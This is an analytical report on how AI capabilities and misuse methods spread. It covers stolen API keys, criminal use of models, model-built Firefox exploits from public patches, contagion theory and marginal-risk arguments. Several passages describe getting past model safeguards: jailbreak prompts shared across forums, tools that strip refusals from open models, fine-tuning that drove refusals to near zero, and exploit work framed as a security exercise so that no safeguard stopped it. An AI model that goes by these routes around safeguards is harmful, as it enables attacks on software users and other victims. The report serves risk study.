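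Decoys can't show how much attackers steal from real companies. Google found one criminal server managing more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys for AI services. Google's November 2026 threat report describes criminals reselling stolen access to powerful models through underground proxies, according to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*.

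A criminal with a stolen API key can use a frontier model months before an open model matches it, and the use is billed to the key owner's account under the owner's name. This access lasts only until the owner notices the charges or the provider cancels the key. The model is also still trained to refuse harmful requests, so someone who buys a stolen key may need a jailbreak prompt as well.

### Routine help and new ability

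Most of the misuse that AI companies report involves routine help. OpenAI concluded in October 2025 that attackers were adding AI to their old methods to work faster, not gaining new offensive abilities from its models. In 2026 a Chinese espionage group used Claude, Gemini or OpenAI's Codex to write attack scripts, draft deceptive emails and fix errors, all of which it could presumably have done more slowly without them. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, said in November 2026 that attackers were still mostly targeting known, unpatched flaws, but much faster and on a larger scale.

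AI can give criminals abilities that others already had. In August 2025 Anthropic described a seller of ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) who charged $400 to $1,200 and apparently could not have built a working product without Claude. In the same report, it described one criminal who used Claude to extort at least 17 organisations, work that would normally have taken a team. These are the more worrying cases of spread because they show people doing things for which they had lacked the skill or the staff. Anthropic chose which cases to publish, so they don't show how common this is.

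There is less evidence of abilities that nobody had before. In May 2026 Google documented the first confirmed case of criminals using an AI-generated attack on a previously unknown flaw, which let them get past two-factor authentication. An invented severity score in the code helped show that AI wrote the attack, but a skilled person might have been able to write the same attack without it.

Attacks without human direction have developed quickly. In September 2026 Google had not yet seen criminals use a fully autonomous system against real targets, though it thought they were heading that way. Its November report describes a program that found and exploited weaknesses with no human involved, and links it to activity against French media, entertainment and education websites. That activity may have begun before Google discovered it, so the change need not have happened within those two months.

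### Secrecy and distrust

People with a working method of misuse don't always want it to spread. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that prompts for defeating safeguards reached prompt-sharing websites an average of 23 days after they appeared on Reddit or the chat service Discord. Some took over 100 days, apparently because the people who had them kept them private.

People probably avoid sharing prompts because sharing makes it easier for the provider to find and block them. Sellers also worry that customers will stop paying for something they can get free. Neither concern applies to a modified open-weight model, which works just as well however many people have it.

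Buyers and people who use free material both have trouble trusting what they get. VulnCheck tracked more than 14,000 public exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) for flaws recorded in 2025. The number rose partly because of AI-written code, much of which was fake or didn't work (VulnCheck, 2026). Peterson (2026) writes in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that when VulnCheck's researchers reject a supposed exploit on GitHub, it is usually because it contains no exploit code.

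AI has made attacks easier to publish, which has made working ones harder to find. Experts can test attacks quickly, so the useless ones mostly hinder beginners. Beginners also gain the most from a seller with a good reputation or a guide that others have tried.

### Security fixes as unintended publication

A software maker can also spread a method of attack by accident. When the maker of an open-source program fixes a flaw, the fix usually appears in the public code before it reaches users. Security specialists call this interval the patch gap. Anyone can compare the old code with the new and work out what was wrong.

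In October 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could do this for the browser Firefox. The Epoch AI team gave the model up to 48 hours per version and only the information that was public when that version came out. GLM-5.3 built working attacks on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours. The attacks would have let an attacker take files from a Firefox user's computer if the user just opened the attacker's web page.

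The $1,000 does not include the cost of the earlier work. The team spent over $100,000 in total, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. A criminal starting from nothing might have to spend much of that. But the result is software, so anyone who bought or copied it could attack the next version for $1,000.

The published fixes were also not enough by themselves. In the attacks on the most recent versions, GLM-5.3 combined a flaw that Mozilla had already fixed in the public code with a second flaw that nobody had published. The team reported the second flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed after about another $100,000 of computing. The team had presented the work to the model as a security exercise, and no provider's safeguards stopped any of it.

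A closed model had already shown the same kind of ability. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview 18 Firefox fixes, and it built working attacks from eight of them. It also built eight complete attacks from 21 Windows fixes, although the source code of Windows isn't public. The tests were too different to show which model is better.

Google's November report describes attackers using language models to watch for software updates, identify the flaw each one fixes and build an attack before users install it. They often have weeks to do this. Companies took a median of 43 days to fix critical flaws in 2025, up from 32 the year before, according to Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026). Dream has seen an attacker produce a working exploit nine hours after a flaw became public.

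Mozilla plans to publish some Firefox fixes at different times, according to Thomas in *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps*. An attacker often needs one flaw to take over the part of Firefox that handles a web page and another to break out of it, and if both fixes are visible at once, the attacker gets hints about both flaws. Mozilla already keeps some of its tests secret until users have the update, because a test can reveal how to trigger the flaw.

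### Why a steady share can hide more attacks

Attackers don't seem to be exploiting a larger share of the flaws that companies and researchers disclose, even if AI makes it very cheap to turn public information into attacks. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) divides the number of flaws that VulnCheck newly listed as exploited by the number published in the same period. The result fell from 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026.

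Flaws that researchers found with AI were no more likely to be useful to attackers than other flaws. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061, or 1.3%. In the first half of the year, they exploited about 200 flaws within a month of publication, a number similar to the same period in earlier years. Garrity concludes that AI's effect was real but modest.

By November the share was still near 1.4%, but the number of published flaws had grown to over 100,000 for the year. VulnCheck had added 1,363 exploited flaws to its list in 2026, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026). It had added 495 in the first half of the year, which leaves 868 in the months since, or roughly twice as many per month. The share held steady because published and exploited flaws both increased rapidly.

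Some of that increase may come from better detection, and other counts differ. Google puts the growth in exploitation at almost 100%, according to *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026). Additions to the US government's much shorter list of exploited flaws rose far less, from 245 in all of 2025 to 283 in 2026 by the autumn, according to NDTV's *AI Is Finding Software Flaws Faster Than The World Can Fix Them* (2026). NDTV sees no wave of attacks so far, but notes that evidence of an attack often appears months later.

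The share is also a poor guide to a case like Firefox. Most published flaws are in obscure software or are of little use to an attacker, so attackers would ignore them however easy they became to exploit. Firefox has about 200 million users, and a single flaw in it could do more damage than thousands of others. None of these counts shows whether the attackers used AI or whether they could have succeeded without it.

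## How diffusion differs from social contagion

Social contagion occurs when exposure to others who have adopted something makes people more likely to adopt it themselves. It is one reason the number of people using an AI tool, or a way of misusing one, might rise. The number can also rise because the tool gets cheaper, a company announces it to everybody on the same day, or many similar people want the same thing.

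Diffusion can happen without contagion. A state that steals a model's weights gains a capability, but probably not because it was following the example of other thieves. Contagion can also happen among people who already have access to a tool. For example, an engineer might have a licence for a coding agent for two months but first open it when the rest of the team does.

The distinction affects how to slow the spread of something harmful. Banning the best-known members of a forum could work well if the others copy them, but it would do little if everyone there had started because new software made it easy.

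### How earlier adopters affect later ones

The economist H. Peyton Young (2009), in *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations*, separates three mechanisms:

- Contagion: people adopt when they come into contact with someone who already has, as with a fashion seen in the street.
- Social influence: people adopt once enough of the group has. Each person has a threshold, such as 10% or 60% of the group.
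- Social learning: people adopt once they have seen enough evidence from earlier adopters that the thing is worth having.

Young uses "contagion" more narrowly than usual. In the ordinary sense, social influence is also social contagion, because people respond to how many others have adopted. Social learning is a borderline case because people respond to results, which they could also learn from a published test without ever meeting an adopter. It therefore makes sense to treat learning from evidence as a separate cause.

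Differences in thresholds can decide how far something spreads. In two of Young's examples, about 16% of people adopt without waiting for anyone. In one population, the other thresholds centre on 50%, and adoption stalls at half the population. In the other, they centre on 10%, and nearly everyone adopts. Someone who saw only the first 16% adopt couldn't tell the two populations apart.

*The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment* (Centola, 2010) makes a related distinction between simple and complex contagion. In simple contagion, one contact is usually enough to spread something, such as a disease or a piece of news. In complex contagion, people usually adopt only after hearing from several others. *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* gives unproven technologies as an example of complex contagion.

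### An S-shaped curve without any contagion

The most common model of adoption comes from a 1969 paper by Frank Bass on sales of new products. Let F(t) be the share of people who have adopted by time t. Among those who have not, the rate of adoption is:

p + qF(t)

Here p is outside influence, such as advertising, and q is the strength of imitation. Since a share 1 − F(t) of the population has yet to adopt, the total grows at the rate:

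dF/dt = (p + qF(t)) × (1 − F(t))

Suppose p is 0.01 and q is 0.5 per month. At launch, people adopt at a rate of 1% a month. Once half of them have adopted, the rate among the rest is 26% a month. If q is zero, growth is fastest on the first day and then slows. If q is larger than p, growth starts slowly, speeds up, and slows again as fewer people are left to adopt, so the curve is S-shaped.

Many people therefore take an S-shaped curve as a sign of contagion, but a falling cost can produce one too. Imagine 1,000 people who would each use a tool if it cost no more than some personal limit. The limits follow a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. The median limit is $1,000, and the standard deviation of the natural logarithm is 1. At a cost of c dollars, the number of adopters is:

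N(c) = 1,000 × Φ(ln(1,000 / c))

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The cost starts at $16,000 and halves each period, and everyone ignores what the others do. The last column of the table shows the Bass model with no outside influence (p = 0), strong imitation (q = 1.18 per period) and nine people who have the tool at the start.

| Period | Cost | Adopters if only cost matters | Adopters if only imitation matters |
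|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $16,000 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | $8,000 | 19 | 28 |
| 3 | $4,000 | 83 | 86 |
| 4 | $2,000 | 244 | 235 |
| 5 | $1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| 6 | $500 | 756 | 765 |
| 7 | $250 | 917 | 914 |
| 8 | $125 | 981 | 972 |

The two columns never differ by more than nine people. An analyst who had only the totals could fit the Bass model to the cost-driven curve and conclude that imitation was strong. The analyst might then recommend silencing the tool's keenest users, which would change nobody's personal limit. The example is plausible for AI, where the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has been falling at least this steeply.

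Young found that the curves differ in subtler ways. In the contagion model, the growth rate divided by F × (1 − F) must keep falling, however much people vary. In the cost example, this ratio falls from 1.73 at 19 adopters to 1.11 at 500, then rises back to 1.73 at 981. A perfect adoption record would therefore rule out contagion in Young's narrow sense, but not thresholds or social learning. Real records are rarely good enough, because the difference is clearest among the last few dozen adopters, where a few miscounted users could hide it.

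Social learning shows up at the start of the adoption curve, where growth always slows because the earliest adopters have not yet produced much evidence for others to learn from. But the first few data points are often the least reliable, and Young does not think any of these tests can replace good data on individuals.

*Innovation diffusion in time and space* (Kandler and Steele, 2009) found that either social influence or differences between people could explain the typical pattern of adoption across both time and place. It concluded that researchers need other information about the setting to work out how much of a delay in adoption comes from learning and how much from economic inequality.

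### Why records of friends' behaviour are not enough

Data on individuals can show that people tend to adopt something soon after their friends do. This doesn't prove that their friends influenced them, because people also tend to befriend others like themselves, who may adopt the same things independently. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) shows that observational data generally can't separate these two explanations.

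Suppose an imaginary child, Ian, would jump off a bridge if his friend Joey did. Joey's example might inspire him. They might instead have become friends because they both like jumping off bridges, or because they both like roller coasters, which appeal to the same sort of person. Or they might both be standing on a bridge that is about to collapse. Stopping Joey would keep Ian from jumping only if Joey's example was the reason.

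The tendency of similar people to form ties is called homophily. It creates a false appearance of influence in three steps:

1. Joey's past behaviour is a clue to Joey's hidden traits, such as a taste for danger.
2. Because friends tend to be alike, Joey's hidden traits are a clue to Ian's.
3. Ian's hidden traits affect what Ian does next.

If two friends, Ian and Joey, share a trait that influenced both their friendship and their behaviour, Joey's past behaviour predicts Ian's future behaviour even if Ian never notices what Joey does. Taking Ian's own past behaviour into account doesn't rule this out. Researchers have to measure the traits that drive the behaviour, or the ones that drive the friendship, and they seldom know what all of these are.

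Shalizi and Thomas tested a popular method for detecting influence between friends. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian, influence should run mainly from Joey to Ian, so some researchers had treated a difference between the two directions as evidence of influence. Shalizi and Thomas ran 5,000 simulations of 400 people who had a hidden trait but did not influence each other. The difference still appeared in about 77% of the runs, compared with the roughly 50% expected by chance.

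Social contagion can also be mistaken for the effect of people's own traits. In another of their simulations, people choose between two options purely by copying their neighbours, who tend to be of the same social type. After a while, one type mostly prefers one option, as if the type caused the preference. Someone who saw that security researchers mostly used one model might assume that it suited their work, when the researchers had only copied one another.

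Shared surroundings can also be mistaken for contagion. Two developers who read the same paper on Monday may both start similar projects on Tuesday without knowing about each other. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) describes shared surroundings, along with homophily, as a nearly universal problem for observational studies of contagion.

### Matched samples, experiments and sharing trees

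Comparing people who are as alike as possible is one way to reduce the problem. *Distinguishing influence-based contagion from homophily-driven diffusion in dynamic networks* (Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan, 2009) studied Yahoo! Go, a mobile app launched in July 2007, among 27.4 million users of Yahoo's messaging service. Friends were two to six times as likely to adopt within two days of each other as they would have been with shuffled adoption dates. This does not prove influence, though many people would have taken it as proof.

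The team used 46 measures of each user, including age, location, phone and reading habits, to estimate how likely each user was to have a friend with the app. It then paired each user who had such a friend with a user who was equally likely to have one but didn't. In the first two-week comparison, people with at least one adopter friend were about nine times as likely to adopt as randomly chosen users, but only about three times as likely as their matched partners. For people with four or more adopter friends, the estimate of influence from the random comparison was up to seven times the estimate from the matched comparison.

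Over the whole period, influence could explain at most 49.8% of adoption by users with an adopter friend. The true share may be much lower because, as Shalizi and Thomas point out, the matching can't account for similarities that Yahoo didn't record. *Multidimensional diffusion processes in dynamic online networks* (Easley, Patacchini and Rojas, 2020) supports their concern. It used machine learning to infer people's preferences from their past adoptions. Matching people on these preferences produced lower estimates of peer influence than matching them on the usual observable traits.

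An experiment can remove homophily by assigning people's contacts at random. Centola recruited 1,528 people from health websites and gave each six or eight anonymous "health buddies". Participants got an email when a buddy joined a new health forum. In half of the networks, a person's buddies were often also each other's buddies, while in the other half the links were random and so reached across the whole network.

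| | Clustered networks | Random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Average share who joined the forum | 53.8% | 38.3% |
| Relative speed of spread | over 4 | 1 |

A second email made people significantly more likely to join, and a third increased the likelihood by a smaller amount. Complex contagion predicts this pattern. In a clustered network, several of a person's buddies are likely to join at about the same time, so the person gets more than one signal.

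The experiment is strong evidence that influence exists, but the behaviour was free, safe and easy. The second email may also have worked partly as a reminder, whoever it was about. The lesson about networks doesn't always hold, either. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) argues that if people sometimes adopt a behaviour before they reach their threshold, links between distant groups speed up complex contagion. A platform that broke up tight groups of users to slow a harmful practice could therefore make it spread faster.

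The path along which something travels is a third kind of evidence. Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, traced about a billion cases in which somebody introduced a video, picture, news story or petition to Twitter. They linked each later post to the most recent earlier post by someone the user followed, which gave a tree for each case. They then measured the average distance between all pairs of people in the tree:

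v = Σ d(i, j) / (n × (n − 1)), summed over every pair i and j in both orders

Here n is the number of people and d(i, j) is the number of links between persons i and j. If one person posts a video and nine followers repost it directly, v is 1.8. If the same ten people pass it along in a single chain, v is 3.7. For a large broadcast from one source, v is close to 2, however many people it reaches.

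About 99% of all posts came from the person who introduced the item or someone one step away. Only about one cascade in 4,000 reached 100 posts. Even the largest picture and video cascades, with 10,000 posts or more, had a median v below 3, so most of their popularity came from big accounts rather than long chains of sharing. Petitions spread more from person to person, with a median v between 7 and 8.

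Goel and colleagues also plotted the growth curves of a sample of cascades. The cascade closest to a pure broadcast and the one most like a chain of sharing had curves of almost the same shape. These real data support the same conclusion as the cost example.

A sharing tree shows who probably passed an item to whom, but not whether the recipient would have found it anyway. It also leaves out everyone who saw the item and ignored it, so it can't be used to calculate how persuasive a contact was.

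### Peer influence on the use of an AI tool

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) looked for peer effects among software engineers at Microsoft. It covered the use of Copilot CLI, an AI agent that programmers run by typing commands, from 5 January to 29 April 2026. Everyone in the sample could have used the tool, which is an advantage over studies of public code, where someone who appears not to use a tool may have used it without leaving a trace.

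Each week, the team counted how many colleagues of each engineer who had never used the tool had used it in the previous 14 days. It then estimated how the odds of a first use changed with that number, comparing engineers in the same week and the same broad division. The team counted engineers as continuing if they used the tool on at least five of the first 14 days.

| Colleagues who used the tool | Change in odds of trying it | Change in odds of continuing |
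|---|---|---|
| At least a quarter of those who exchange code reviews with the engineer | +54% | similar |
| More than a quarter of those under the same manager's manager | +216% | +66% |
| The engineer's own manager | +82% | +22% |

Murphy-Hill and colleagues write in their summary that first use "spread primarily through social networks". They later acknowledge that they can't separate peer influence from homophily, so their evidence doesn't fully support that statement.

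The results give a reason to doubt that engineers learned from each other's example. If they had, the association should have been strongest among engineers who review each other's code, since they see each other's work. Instead, it was strongest among everyone under the same senior manager, many of whom may hardly know each other. These engineers hear the same announcements and attend the same training. A senior manager who urged a whole department to try the tool would produce this pattern, and comparing engineers within a broad division wouldn't remove it, since a division can contain many departments.

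This comparison isn't exact, because a quarter of a large department is far more people than a quarter of a few reviewers. Some real peer influence is also likely, given the results of experiments elsewhere. But the study can't show how much, and employees of a company that sells the tool wrote it.

Engineers' earlier habits also mattered. Those who had used the older Copilot in their code editors on more than 60 days in the previous three months had 83% higher odds of trying the new tool than those who had never used it. The researchers controlled for this habit, but other tastes they couldn't measure probably affect adoption in the same way, and people with similar tastes often end up in the same teams.

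*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), another workplace study, came closer to an experiment on peers. It describes a trial that randomized which workers got access to Microsoft's Copilot, but not how many of their close colleagues did. Even in the half of the sample with more close colleagues who had access, only 37% of coworkers had it on average. The trial measured how Copilot changed people's work rather than what made them start using it. A company could measure peer influence directly by giving early access to 10% of the members of some randomly chosen teams and 60% of the members of others, then opening the tool to everyone and recording who starts using it.

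### Five AI cases

No comparable experiment exists for the main ways AI capabilities and misuse methods have spread, so any judgement about what caused that spread has to rely on timing and circumstances.

The appearance of other reasoning models after OpenAI's o1 is consistent with rivals responding to an announcement and learning from evidence, since they all heard about o1 on the same day and its scores showed that the method worked. The leading laboratories also resembled one another, so some may already have been working on the idea. If developers had been copying one another more generally, each should have acted soon after the rivals it watched most closely, but there are too few developers to detect such a pattern. As with multiple discovery, dated internal records would help most in distinguishing these explanations, especially records showing whether each project's budget grew after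 o1.

In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher's answers. This transfer of ability is diffusion but not contagion, because the student isn't responding to anyone's example. Contagion could only affect a developer's decision to use the method, and low cost and good published results seem enough to explain that decision. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies on the same day, but this isn't evidence that they imitated one another, because the shared date is that of Anthropic's announcement. Companies that are short of computing power also have the same reason to distil. Showing contagion would require knowing when each company started and what it knew about the others at the time. Anthropic's account records might provide the dates, but they are unlikely to show what the companies knew.

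Copied weights spread mostly by broadcast, since one link on a public site can reach thousands of people. But on BitTorrent, which carried the leaked LLaMA files, each new downloader becomes another source and can make the next download easier. The number of copies could then rise along a curve like the Bass model's even if no one persuaded anyone else to download them.

Contagion may matter more when developers choose which model to build on. They might choose Qwen because so many others have, or because it comes in convenient sizes. Download totals can't separate these reasons without data on how each person found the model. Hugging Face could test for contagion by hiding download counts from a random half of its visitors and comparing what the two halves choose.

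The surge in modified models after a tool automated the removal of safeguards is consistent with a sudden drop in the skill and time needed to make them. Contagion usually takes time to build, so a jump within a month suggests that many people already wanted to make such models. They still had to hear about the tool, and researchers can't tell from monthly totals whether they read one popular post or heard from friends. Researchers would need to know when each account first used the tool, what it had uploaded before, and whom its owner had followed or talked to. They could then match similar accounts, as Aral and colleagues did with Yahoo users.

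Prompt sharing is the most likely of the five to involve contagion. Jailbreak prompts pass from user to user, and trying one is free and takes a minute, so one contact should be enough for someone to try it, as in simple contagion. The user learns at once whether the prompt works. Buying a criminal chatbot from a stranger is riskier, so buyers may wait until several people have vouched for the seller, as in complex contagion.

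A prompt that thousands of people use may have come from one popular post. Shen and colleagues' data show how long prompts took to move between platforms, but not who passed them on or how many readers ignored them. An AI company could see from its logs which accounts used the same prompt and when, but not where their users found it.

*Distinguishing mechanisms of social contagion from local network view* presents a method that might help with such records. It estimates whether a person adopted something because of outside influence, simple contagion or complex contagion, using only the history of that person and their contacts. The published tests used artificial data, and accuracy varied with how strong each kind of contagion was.

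The best response to each case depends on what caused the spread. Where similarity explains most of it, Aral and colleagues recommend reaching people by their characteristics rather than their connections. *Can longitudinal generalized estimating equation models distinguish network influence and homophily?* gives the example of hospitals that work together because they already have similar practices. In that case, changing which hospitals are linked would be unlikely to spread better practice. The table applies this reasoning to the five AI cases and lists a measure that could slow the spread under each cause.

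| Case | Falling cost | Announcement or evidence | Similar people with similar aims | Other people's example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models | Limit access to chips | Delay publishing the results | Rules for every developer above a certain size | An agreement among the leading developers |
| Distillation | Block fake accounts and resellers | Hide the teacher's reasoning, so that trials disappoint | Rules for all developers, not only those already accused | Penalties for a prominent user of the method |
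| Copied weights | Remove versions made for cheap hardware | Remove prominent links | Offer a safer model that suits the same users | Hide download counts and rankings |
| Modified models | Make safeguards harder to remove | Keep the removal tool out of search results | Give vetted security testers a supervised service | Act against the makers whom others copy |
| Prompt sharing | Make new accounts harder to get | Remove the most-read posts | Watch for accounts with similar histories of misuse | Close groups whose members vouch for prompts |

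Some measures work regardless of what caused the spread. A provider can block a prompt without knowing how people heard about it. Because released weights can be copied, a developer has to act before release, when there is no adoption curve to study.

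## Does wider spread lead to more harm?

Slowing the spread of AI makes people safer only if the spread does harm. The usual argument that it does has five premises:

1. Dangerous capabilities become widely available within months of the first model to have them.
2. Safeguards don't travel with them.
3. Some of the people who get them want to do harm.
4. Those people can put the capabilities to effective use.
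5. Defenders don't adapt in time.

If all five are true of the same capability, its spread will lead to more harm than if it had stayed where it was. How true they are depends on the kind of misuse. Someone who wants to make sexual deepfakes meets few obstacles at any step, while someone planning a biological attack could easily fail at the fourth. The argument also leaves out benefits, so a person can accept all of it and still think wide access is worth the harm.

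### What a new release adds

The first premise has good evidence behind it, since the best open-weight models were only four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking when AISI tested them. But a capability can spread widely without adding much danger if people could already do the same thing in another way. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call the added danger marginal risk: how much open models increase the risk of misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already allow. They recommend estimating it in six steps:

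1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Find out how much of this harm happens without open models.
3. Find out what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm despite those defences.
5. Judge how easily defenders could deal with the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies, on subjects from phishing to bioweapons, and found that six had left at least one step in assessing marginal risk incomplete. They then went through the steps themselves and found that the marginal risk was low for automatically finding software flaws, because attackers had used tools for this for years and defenders could use the new ones too. The marginal risk was considerable for sexual deepfakes, because a fine-tuned open model let people with no expertise make images of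 a particular person, and there was no good defence.

The first of these answers is now out of date. In early 2024 they knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully used an open model to find flaws. By October 2026, an open-weight model had built working attacks on Firefox in a test. The framework allowed for such a change, since its sixth step made clear that the answer depended on the balance between attackers and defenders staying much the same. But even if a developer redoes the estimate every year, it can't take back a model it released based on an earlier estimate.

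In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), working for OpenAI, estimated the worst-case risks of gpt-oss-120b before its release. They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. Playing this attacker, they first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained two versions to be as dangerous as possible, one with biology questions and a web browser and the other with 264 hacking challenges.

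The biology version was generally the most capable open-weight model in the comparison, but not by much. On four outside tests, it averaged about three to five points more than DeepSeek-R1 with a browser and did about as well as OpenAI's closed model o3. It did worse than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own tests. The hacking version hardly improved, and neither it nor o3 could complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI concluded that the marginal risk was small and released the model.

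This conclusion is more believable because the test probably overestimated what gpt-oss would add. The team didn't give the rival open models the same dangerous training, so it probably underestimated them. But OpenAI was assessing its own product, and the team acknowledged that better tools or more data might have made gpt-oss perform better.

A larger problem is that small increases in risk can accumulate. Suppose ten people would each attempt some attack, with a 1% chance of success. A new open model raises the chance to 3%, so the expected number of successful attacks goes from 0.1 to 0.3. If four more releases add two percentage points each, the expected number reaches 1.1, eleven times the original, though each release added only 0.2. Wallace and colleagues give this warning themselves and recommend that developers also consider the absolute risk.

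The result also depends on the baseline. If every developer compares its model with the best open model of the previous month, every release will look nearly harmless. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) notes that a shared baseline is often hard to establish. To avoid this problem with research papers, *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) suggests that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, rather than point out that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. This approach would work for models too.

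### Whether closed models are any safer

OpenAI's test is also strong evidence for the second premise, because a little extra training was enough to remove the refusals. Some open models refuse few requests to begin with. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks in tests by the non-profit SaferAI. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many of the hacking tasks that SaferAI couldn't finish the test.

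Releasing an open model adds less risk if attackers can get the same help from a closed one, and closed models' safeguards fail too. The non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's refusals on almost any subject) for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Kapoor and colleagues argue that searching a program for flaws is not misuse in itself, so even a company that watches every request may be unable to tell an attacker from a security tester.

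This weakens the second premise but doesn't refute it, because a closed provider can still block jailbreaks it learns about and close the accounts of people who use them. These measures matter most for long projects, in which an attacker would have to go unnoticed for weeks.

### Who wants to do harm, and who can

Hardly anyone disputes the third premise for fraud, extortion or sexual images, for which criminals and abusers already use AI. It is less clear how many people want to kill on a large scale. Probably very few do, but a single success could cause a catastrophe.

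Causing harm also takes both intent and ability. Zhang proposes that developers describe the attackers they have in mind before testing a model, using six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Otherwise people can mistake a reassuring result about one type of attacker for a result about all of them. For example, a test with untrained volunteers could not show whether a model would help a moderately resourced state programme to develop weapons of mass destruction, which Zhang says Anthropic could not confidently rule out for Claude Opus 4.6.

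Adoption-capacity theory, the best-developed theory of why some groups can't use technology they already have, comes from military history. Horowitz (2010), in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, studied innovations including aircraft carriers, nuclear weapons and suicide terrorism. To adopt one, a state or group needs enough money to buy or build the technology and the organisational capacity to change how it recruits, trains and operates. The theory explains why owning a new weapon doesn't always bring much military power.

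The theory does not clearly count against the fourth premise, even though few criminals have much money or a large organisation. Horowitz also found that innovations requiring great upheaval can favour small, nimble groups, because the richest states are often too bureaucratic to change. Open weights greatly reduce the money needed, and a small gang has few established procedures to change. If the theory applies to AI misuse, a hospital would probably find it harder to adapt than a ransomware gang would.

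Horowitz measured this flexibility by the age of terrorist groups, but critics in an exchange published by H-Diplo/ISSF argue that size would be a better measure. A new, small gang would presumably count as flexible by either measure.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast AI improves. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials will still take years. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) made a similar argument about armies, comparing AI to electricity or the combustion engine, whose effects depended on what organisations did with them.

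Two of the three, Kapoor and Narayanan, don't think this is equally true of misuse, so harm may arrive sooner. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they write that an attacker doesn't have to go through the slow process of organisational adoption, which seems right. A hospital that wants to use AI to defend its network has to find a budget, choose a supplier, check the privacy rules and train its staff. The gang attacking it can start on the day it downloads the model. The argument about organisations therefore gives little reason to doubt the fourth premise, and it is one of the best reasons to believe the fifth.

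The better objections to the fourth premise concern skill and materials. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching public code on a private computer could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay hidden inside a company's network probably couldn't. Later open models need far fewer attempts, so this obstacle is shrinking.

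A biological attacker needs dangerous materials, specialised equipment and practical laboratory skill, and a better model doesn't remove these obstacles so easily. Even after its dangerous training, gpt-oss was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Two studies from 2024, cited by Kapoor and colleagues, found that language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in getting the information needed for a biological attack, but they tested much weaker models. By July 2025 OpenAI was treating ChatGPT Agent as if it could give beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The 2024 results are therefore not reliable evidence about newer models, though the fourth premise is still less certain for biology than for hacking.

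### When new knowledge helps defenders more

Spreading a capability gives it to defenders as well as attackers, so the fifth premise depends partly on which side benefits more. Shevlane and Dafoe describe what determines this when researchers publish.

Publication most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but couldn't have discovered it themselves. Who falls in this zone depends on what researchers publish. A new idea mainly helps experts who were close to having it, while code helps people who couldn't have written their own. Model weights help those who can't afford to train a model.

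Defenders gain from knowledge only if they can use it and didn't already have it. Their gain also depends on how many people will work on a defence, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it. These conditions are mostly favourable for software flaws. A programmer can often write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically.

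Locks, unlike software, can't be fixed by sending out an update. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete solution was to replace the whole lock system in each building. Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse is often more like the locks, because it exploits normal social behaviour. For example, criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone relied on people recognising each other by voice, which no update can change.

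Software that detects AI-generated material gives limited protection. The makers of Grover, a model that wrote fake news articles, also built a detector for them. But articles that got past the detector were harder to detect from then on, unless the makers retrained it on many of them. A telephone company trying to catch fake voices might have to monitor everyone's calls and would sometimes interrupt real ones. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research reduces security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

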